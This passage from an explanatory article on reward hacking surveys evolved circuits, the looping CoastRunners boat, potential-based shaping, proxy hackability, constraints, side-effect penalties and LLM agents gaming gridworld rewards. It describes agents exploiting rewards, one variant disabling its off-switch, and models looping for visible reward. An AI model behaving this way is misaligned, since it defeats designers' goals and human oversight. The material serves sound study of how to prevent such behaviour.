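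Thompson had to repair this score before he could use it. The instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that just passed its input through earned some fitness, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. He could not remove this difference from the instrument itself, so he multiplied the two readings by constants about 0.7 percent apart, chosen so that these circuits scored zero.

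After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the output appeared perfect. To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values one after another and checked whether anything changed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet holding one of these few constant severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

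Thompson wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon offered, so none of this counts as reward hacking by his own standards. The evolved circuit did the task with remarkably few parts, but it depended on conditions he had not chosen. It worked across the range of about 10 °C that had occurred during the experiment, and began to make errors when he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

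Thompson then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. But when he moved this new population back to the first corner, its best circuit did worse. The extra evolution had adapted the circuits to the new corner without making them work everywhere.

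Thompson proposed a repair that resembles domain randomization with real parts. He would take about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary their supply voltage, and score each circuit on all of them. The chips could run side by side, so this would not slow evolution down. He warned that the repair might not work, because he couldn't expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. He took up robustness again in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

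### The evolved radio

Layzell's own circuits provided the oddest examples. He built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement, and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, at 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the fitness function:

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[4pt] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

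Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and $k$ is a constant. Layzell added the reward for strength because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so without it evolution had nothing to start from.

Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well although an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Evolution had connected them to an open switch with a very high resistance, which made the circuit sensitive enough to pick up the signals. Holding a hand near one of the circuits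 that did not oscillate often raised its output voltage.

Layzell had expected interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz, but not from the computers. He set the threshold in the fitness function at 60 Hz so that a circuit picking up mains hum would score nothing for its frequency.

Layzell could not change the physics of radio waves, but he could have repaired the environment by putting a grounded metal case around the board, which would probably have blocked the signals. He could also have repaired the grader by sampling for longer than 2 milliseconds or by testing each circuit again in another room. Bird and Layzell report no such test, and they were more interested in the radio as a success. They present it as the second device ever to build its own new kind of sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

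Shielding would not have removed the other dependencies they describe. Some early circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current leaked to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite filters on the power supply. Those circuits would start again, with the iron on or off, if the computer reloaded them, but not if it set the switches in a different order. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type could shift the frequency by 30 percent.

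Two years after Layzell's robustness paper with Thompson, he and Bird reported that circuits evolved in this way still do not always generalize well. They compare the circuits to species that can specialize because their habitats do not change. Restricting what the circuits may use makes them easier to understand, but it also removes the chance of evolving something new.

### Knowing what to vary

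Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, since a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer put in. A list of conditions to vary is limited in the same way, because it contains only what someone thought to include. Peng and colleagues listed delay and sensor noise, and their arm worked. Thompson listed chips, temperatures and voltages after seeing his circuit fail. Probably nobody would have thought to list the order in which a computer sets its switches.

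The 2021 review recommends varying only a few important quantities at first, because the computation needed to average over worlds grows exponentially with the number of quantities varied. Too little variation has no effect, and too much prevents the policy from learning the task.

Some methods choose the ranges automatically. A team at OpenAI that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube widened the range of each quantity until performance dropped too far. Other researchers run the policy on the real robot and shift the simulated ranges towards what they measure, which takes time on the robot. Both methods adjust only quantities that a designer has already thought of.

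Domain randomization also works only on exploits that depend on something that can be varied. The arm that flipped a Lego brick to collect the grasping reward could have done so with a heavy or light brick, on a rough or smooth table. A robot hand that can fool its human judges may do so at any level of friction. In those cases the fault is in how the designers score the task, so they would have to change the reward or the grader.

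## The bicycle and the boat race: correcting the reward

Designers can prove that their correction works for one common kind of reward fault, which comes from bonuses for partial progress. The 0.25 that the brick-stacking arm received for lifting a brick was one such bonus. Researchers call the use of these bonuses reward shaping.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Shaping comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for small steps towards a desired behaviour. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away.

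The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the bonus while approaching the goal on one side of each circle and received no penalty for moving away on the other. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' admission that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

As with the flipped brick, changing the simulator would not have helped. The natural repair is to penalize riding away. If the penalty is smaller than the bonus, riding in circles still earns reward. If it is larger, the agent may avoid a detour that it needs to take.

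### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the goal gets closer. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

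$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy with this bonus is also the best policy without it, and vice versa, whatever potential the designer picks.

A smaller version of an example in Klassen's slides shows the difference. An agent starts at either a far place or a near place, and it can reach the goal only from the near place. Each step between the two places gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The faulty bonus is 3 for moving from far to near. The corrected bonus uses potentials of 0 for the far place, 3 for the near place and 0 for the goal. For now there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

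| Move | No bonus | Faulty bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to near | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Near to far | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| One full loop | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Near to goal | 100 | 100 | 100 − 3 = 97 |

With the faulty bonus, every loop earns 1, so an agent with unlimited time does best by never reaching the goal. The corrected bonus adds 3 on the way in and subtracts 3 on the way back, so each loop earns −2, as it did originally. Going straight from the far place to the goal earns 99 both with no bonus (−1 + 100) and with the corrected one (2 + 97).

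The formula includes the factor $\gamma$ because later rewards are discounted. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent gained 3 on the way in and lost 3 on the way back. The loss would come one step later and count as only 2.7, so each loop would give a net gain of 0.3. The formula reduces the first bonus to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the gain and loss cancel.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

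$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The remaining term $-\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent started. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the last state's term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The bonuses therefore shift the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

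Ng and colleagues took a different route, which Klassen describes. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding the bonus changes this to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

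They also proved that if a bonus for moving between states does not have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment. For a designer who knows nothing about the environment, the only safe choices are therefore to use a bonus of this form or to rescale the reward.

Tasks that end need one more condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ must not depend on what the agent does, and that designers usually ensure this by giving every final state a potential of zero. For example, if a fall ended the bicycle ride and the state "fallen over beside the goal" had a potential of 9, the agent could ride up to the goal, fall over and keep most of those points.

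The proof holds for any potential, but some make learning easier than others. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the best total reward achievable from it. Ng and colleagues estimated this for a grid on which a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step had a reward of -1, so their estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

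### Bonuses in actual training

The proof compares policies by their total reward and does not cover how training gets from one policy to another. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, an agent that starts with $\Phi$ as its estimate of how good each state is makes the same updates as an agent that receives the bonuses. The potential then acts as an initial guess that experience can correct. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming this equivalence for policies trained with neural networks.

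Agents can also fail to reach the best policy. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, tested two kinds of potential-based bonus. One slightly destabilized learning, and the agent settled on a worse policy. The other made learning more stable and led to the best policy.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus that encourages a language model to find varied solutions. The bonus is designed not to change which policy is best, but its developers still expected that the model might pursue it during training and neglect the task. They therefore capped the bonus, reduced its weight as training went on, and gave it only for correct solutions.

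Some later versions of the theorem have turned out to be wrong. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any bonus into potential-based form. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

The original theorem has become more useful now that designers use language models to create bonuses. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to supply the potentials. Even if the potentials are wrong or change during training, the best policy stays the same.

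Many such systems lack this protection. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives Text2Reward and Eureka as examples, where a bad output from the language model can change the best policy. It recommends the potential-based form unless designers can justify another. Even with that form, the guarantee no longer holds if more than about 1 percent of the model's scores are malformed or out of range.

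*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the bonuses its method generates have no guarantee. It notes that a bonus repeated at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing a task, the same problem as with the bicycle. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each bonus added to a language model's reward gives the model something new to exploit.

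### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

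The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. To make it so, a designer would have to take the points back whenever a target reappeared. If each fallen target added 10 to the potential, the boat would gain 30 for knocking over three targets and lose 30 when they came back, so circling the lagoon would earn nothing overall.

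That alone would not have repaired the boat race. If an agent receives only potential-based bonuses, every policy earns the same total and there is nothing to learn. The designers would also need a reward for finishing the race, and OpenAI's post does not mention one. By the theorem, adding potential-based bonuses does not change which policy is best, even when the original reward is wrong. If OpenAI had kept the game's score and added a potential-based bonus for progress along the track, circling the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing.

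OpenAI proposed three ways to get a better objective without changing the game. An agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts or share control with it, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since racing games usually reward finishing.

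The post offers these as directions for research and does not report trying any of them on the boat. It describes how the third could fail. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as a minor problem even where the stakes are higher. If a neural network supplies the reward, it may also give high scores to strange situations that nobody wants.

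### When a stand-in reward is safe

All three proposals would produce a new stand-in for what the designers want, which researchers call a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

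$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In that case, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy score and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner prefers the two clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

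A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed list of rooms. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Switching to a policy that always cleans only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the value to the owner to 1.

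Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks policies identically to the true reward is as hard to write as the true reward, and a proxy that scores them all the same is useless.

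The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a sum over states and actions, in which the reward for each is multiplied by how often the policy visits it (discounted as usual). Each reward function can therefore be treated as an arrow in the space of visit counts, and the total rises fastest in the direction of the arrow. Call the two arrows $r_1$ and $r_2$, keeping only the parts that can affect a comparison between policies. If random policies allow small changes in any direction, consider the change

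$$d = \frac{r_1}{|r_1|} - \frac{r_2}{|r_2|}$$

Unless the arrows point the same way, a small step along $d$ raises the proxy total in proportion to $|r_1|(1 - \cos\theta)$ and lowers the true total in proportion to $|r_2|(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows. For the cleaning robot, a step along $d$ means cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often.

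The result still holds if the set contains only policies within some small margin of the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in the finite environments that Skalse and colleagues study, are different. Skalse and colleagues claimed that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The correction matters for a set of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. If the true reward favours the first policy, a proxy that also favours the first is equivalent, one that favours the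 second is hackable, and one that scores them equally is constant.

The same paper extends the impossibility result to world models, which are simulators trained from data instead of written by hand. It finds no exception for them like the one for finite sets.

### How far to rely on it

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy in training. Optimizing a hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

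The strict definition is still in use. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models trained on several rewards at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it for a narrower guarantee that compares only two policies. Under the conditions of its theorem, the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. This is closer to what a designer needs, but training may stop at a policy other than the best one, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

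Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting, then checking it before deployment. They also suggest restricting the available policies or limiting how far training optimizes the proxy reward.

Potential-based shaping passes even their strict test, because it preserves the original reward's ranking of all policies. Like Ofria's final rule for his digital organisms, it closes exploits that nobody has noticed yet, and a designer can know that circling earns no bonus without watching the bicycle. This makes it a reliable repair for a faulty bonus, but only if the original reward is right. That is a reasonable assumption when the task is to reach a place or cross a finishing line, because a program can check the result. The proof gives no protection when a person has to judge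 the result or when the designers have left out something they care about.

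## Safety constraints and side-effect penalties: forbidding what the reward omits

Designers who cannot change the world the agent acts in can add a rule against a harm that the reward omits. The rule may limit how much of a particular harm the agent causes, penalize large effects on the surroundings, or keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. All of these repair the objective rather than the environment, because the harmful action would still work if the agent took it.

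### A price that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning, introduced with the flipped brick, caps the total cost that a policy may incur. Training usually enforces the cap by putting a price on the cost, called a multiplier and written $\lambda$. The agent maximizes

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - V\big)$$

where $R(\pi)$, $C(\pi)$ and $V$ are the total reward, the total cost and the limit, as before. After each round of training, the program updates the price with a step size $\alpha$:

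$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - V)\big)$$

The price rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when it stays below it.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a trip across a flower bed and 6 for a trip by road. Its designers give the flower bed a cost of 1 and the road a cost of 0, set the limit at 0.1 per trip, and choose $\alpha = 1$. The price starts at 0, so the robot crosses the flower bed, and the price rises by 0.9 per round. After five rounds the price is 4.5, which leaves the flower bed worth 5.5, less than the road's 6, so the robot takes the road. The price then falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 4, when the robot crosses the flower bed once and the price rises by 0.9 again. In the long run the robot crosses the flower bed in one round out of ten, the most the limit allows.

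Unlike a fixed penalty, a constraint lets designers set a limit on harm and leaves training to find the penalty needed to meet it. If the trip across the flower bed earned 30, a fixed penalty of 5 would no longer stop the robot, but training under a constraint would raise the penalty to about 24. Designers who want no trampling at all have to set the limit to zero.

The penalty applies only to costs that somebody wrote down. Suppose a path through a neighbour's garden earns 9 and nobody gave it a cost. The robot switches to the garden as soon as the penalty goes above 1. In the long run, it takes the garden path on nine trips out of ten and crosses the flower bed on the tenth, which satisfies the constraint without ever using the road. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward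 to specifying constraints and weights.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the cost from examples instead of writing it by hand. They worked on language models trained with human feedback, where the reward is the score given by a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Their program compares a language model's answers before and after this training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

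The program then splits the reconstructed reward into many small features, such as padding or stock phrases of refusal. It flags the features that contribute unusually much to the score of answers already known to be hacked. Beigi and colleagues call the flagged features the hacking part of the reward and the rest the clean part. One of their repairs maximizes the clean part and caps the hacking part, typically at 10 to 20 percent of its original level, using the same kind of adjustable price. They compared it with other repairs on known forms of reward hacking:

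| Training method | Proxy score minus true score | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Fixed penalty on the hacking part | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap on the hacking part | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The cap did about as well as the fixed penalty. Dropping the hacking part from the reward had already reduced the gap between proxy and true score to 0.62, so much of the improvement probably came from finding the right features. The program needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples to find them. As Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, somebody must therefore already know what the hacking looks like, which limits the method on hacks that nobody anticipated. It would not penalise a robot for crossing the neighbour's garden until somebody had collected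 examples of robots doing so.

### Penalizing large effects

Side-effect penalties are meant to work without a list of harms. In the general form given by *Be Considerate* (2021), the penalty is proportional to the difference between the state the agent reaches and a baseline state. The designer must choose the baseline and how to measure the difference.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects by the change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, addresses a weakness in the usual cycle of finding a fault and correcting the reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a faulty reward, correcting the reward does not repair the equipment. Such damage hinders many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

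The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most total reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\;\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

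where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the agent has three auxiliary rewards and could collect 10 under each if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck, lowers two of these to 4 and 7. The changes add up to 9, and dividing by 30 gives 0.3. With $\beta = 0.67$, the push costs the agent 0.2. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and walking around the crate takes only a couple of extra steps, the agent does better by walking around.

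Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. Each world had a side effect that the reward ignored, such as the stuck crate, a collision with a walking person or a disabled off-switch. An ordinary agent caused all three. An agent that had the penalty and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world got the best outcome in all five worlds. In the crate world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

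Every tested variant of the penalty failed at least one test. When the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break, which cancelled its measured effect. When the comparison was with the starting state, the agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving. A variant that penalized only losses of ability left the agent free to disable its off-switch, because staying on increases what an agent can do. A version that learned without planning also disabled the switch, because the consequences came too late for the penalty to register them.

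The penalty can also be too strong. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, after which the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, so for any $\beta$ above 1 it never reached the goal.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) replaced the random auxiliary rewards with a single one that the program learned from the environment. According to *Be Considerate*, this worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would make an agent cautious in worlds it can only partly observe. To choose such rewards, designers would again have to list some of what matters, though a robot that had learned to handle vases would at least avoid every kind of damage to vases.

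### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues limit how far the agent may move from a policy that people already trust. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in familiar situations. In simulated traffic, for instance, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. They trained a few self-driving cars to raise average speed, and the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the link between speed and journey time had never been tested in that situation.

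Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy. Let $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_T$ be the amounts by which a new policy beats the trusted one on the proxy and on the true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta_T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

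The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies behave. It is calculated by dividing how often each situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the trusted policy, averaging these ratios over the situations and actions that occur under the new policy, and subtracting 1.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the new policy gains 1.5 on the proxy. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward must have risen by at least $(1.5 - 0.6 \times 2)/0.8 = 0.375$. If $\chi^2 = 9$, the bound is negative, so the gain on the proxy no longer guarantees any gain in true reward. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Nobody has to describe the blocked on-ramp in advance, because the penalty applies to any behavior that is rare under the trusted policy.

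Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence, but apply it to the choice of action at each step. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, this can miss a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one, because the two look similar at every step even though the new policy eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The KL divergence also grows more slowly than $\chi^2$. If a situation occurs 0.1 percent of the time under the trusted policy and half the time under the new one, it adds about 250 to $\chi^2$ but only about 3 to the KL divergence.

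They compared the methods on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better, with each penalty at the best strength they tried.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
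| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented the collapse on every task, but it also penalizes unusual behaviour that is good, and the improvement over the trusted policy varied. It achieved about 85 percent of the possible gain in the traffic and insulin tasks, and about 11 percent in the pandemic simulation.

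*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that these results are somewhat flattering, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which designers don't have. Liu and colleagues also found that some policies trained with the penalty still entered situations that never occur under the trusted policy, where the theorem does not apply. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the small neural network that estimates how unusual each situation is for too short a time, and training it longer greatly reduced these visits. The network detected no such visits in the pandemic and insulin simulations under any method, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed some.

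### The next loophole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the general problem with prohibitions the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid an agent's top-ranked plan but leave its goal unchanged, the agent will choose the best remaining plan, which will often resemble the forbidden one and share its faults. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) under the name "loophole principle". If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally fail to write rules that stop it from doing so, much as they have failed to write tax laws without loopholes.

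The argument depends on the rewards, as the delivery robot shows. The garden path earned 9 and the road 6, so when a rule forbade the flower bed, the robot took the garden path. If the garden path had earned 5, the same rule would have worked, because the robot would have taken the road even though nobody had forbidden the garden. Rules can therefore have loopholes, as long as the intended behaviour earns more than every exploit they leave open. This is hard to check in a complicated world, because the designers would have to know which exploits remain.

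Yudkowsky and Russell describe agents that look for ways to reach a goal. An agent that does not plan can still end up exploiting the next loophole, because the training process does the searching. Krcah's jumping creatures had no knowledge of how they were scored, yet when he changed the fitness measure, evolution replaced the towers with poles that kicked up their feet. The conveyor-belt agent did plan its steps, but it was not trying to get around a rule either. It put the vase back because doing so lowered the penalty.

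The argument is weaker when the search stops. If designers finish training a simple policy and then add a filter that blocks certain actions, the policy doesn't look for substitutes. It may still do something else harmful, but only by chance. The search starts again if they resume training with the filter in place, or if the agent can plan new approaches while it works.

A search can also be too weak to find the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 in the AI Safety Gridworlds, small worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. The worlds designed to test faulty rewards have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid and the available actions but were not told the goal.

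In one world, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a short path that it should not take, but the supervisor is sometimes absent. The models took the path whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In the crate world that Turner and colleagues also used, the visible reward exceeded the hidden score by 6 to 10 points for all four models, a gap that Çağatan and Zhao do not consider large.

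Good hidden scores could also be accidental. In a world with an off-switch, one Qwen model scored 41.3 because it mistook the tile that shuts the agent down for an item to collect, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave if it understood the tile.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, in a boat race modelled on CoastRunners, the two largest models stepped back and forth on a single tile. They scored about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score, where completing laps would give about 50. Finer feedback on individual steps, longer memory, prompts to explore and added randomness did not fix the problem in the worlds where Çağatan and Zhao tried them.

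Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps would also earn about 50 on the visible reward, more than twice as much as the loop. The models never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce it. A rule against the loop might have worked here, because the best remaining behaviour may well have been the intended one. They tested no constraint or side-effect penalty, so this is a guess.

Their training did include a weak KL penalty, presumably for moving away from the starting model. A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, because the starting models were too poor to serve as trusted policies. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the trusted policy's. With the starting model as the trusted policy, the looping boat would apparently not count as reward hacking, because its hidden score had gone up.

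### Uncertainty instead of prohibitions

Russell's own answer to the loophole principle is to remove the incentive to look for loopholes instead of adding rules. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose a factory robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its owner. Going ahead has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the owner answers correctly, the owner will approve the plan only if it is worth 10, so asking has an expected value of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to ask, even though no rule requires it.

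This reason disappears once the robot is sure it knows the owner's preferences, even if it is wrong. Turner and colleagues point out that the approach also assumes that the robot considers the right objective among the possible ones, a weakness that Ryan Carey demonstrated in 2018. They suggest that their penalty makes agents accept shutdown without this assumption, because shutdown changes an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal.

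Liu and colleagues apply uncertainty without asking anybody questions. Their agent considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the trusted policy, and maximizes its result under the worst of them. In the notation above, this means maximizing

$$r\,\Delta_P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_P^2}$$

The formula closely resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' penalized reward. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.5 and $\chi^2 = 4$, it guarantees a true gain of about 0.41 instead of 0.375. An agent that is cautious about its objective in this way therefore stays close to the trusted policy, much as it would if ordered to.

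Liu and colleagues tested this on the same five tasks. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and were competitive on the true reward. Liu's team still had to choose $r$, which nobody knows in practice, and their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### Use outside test beds

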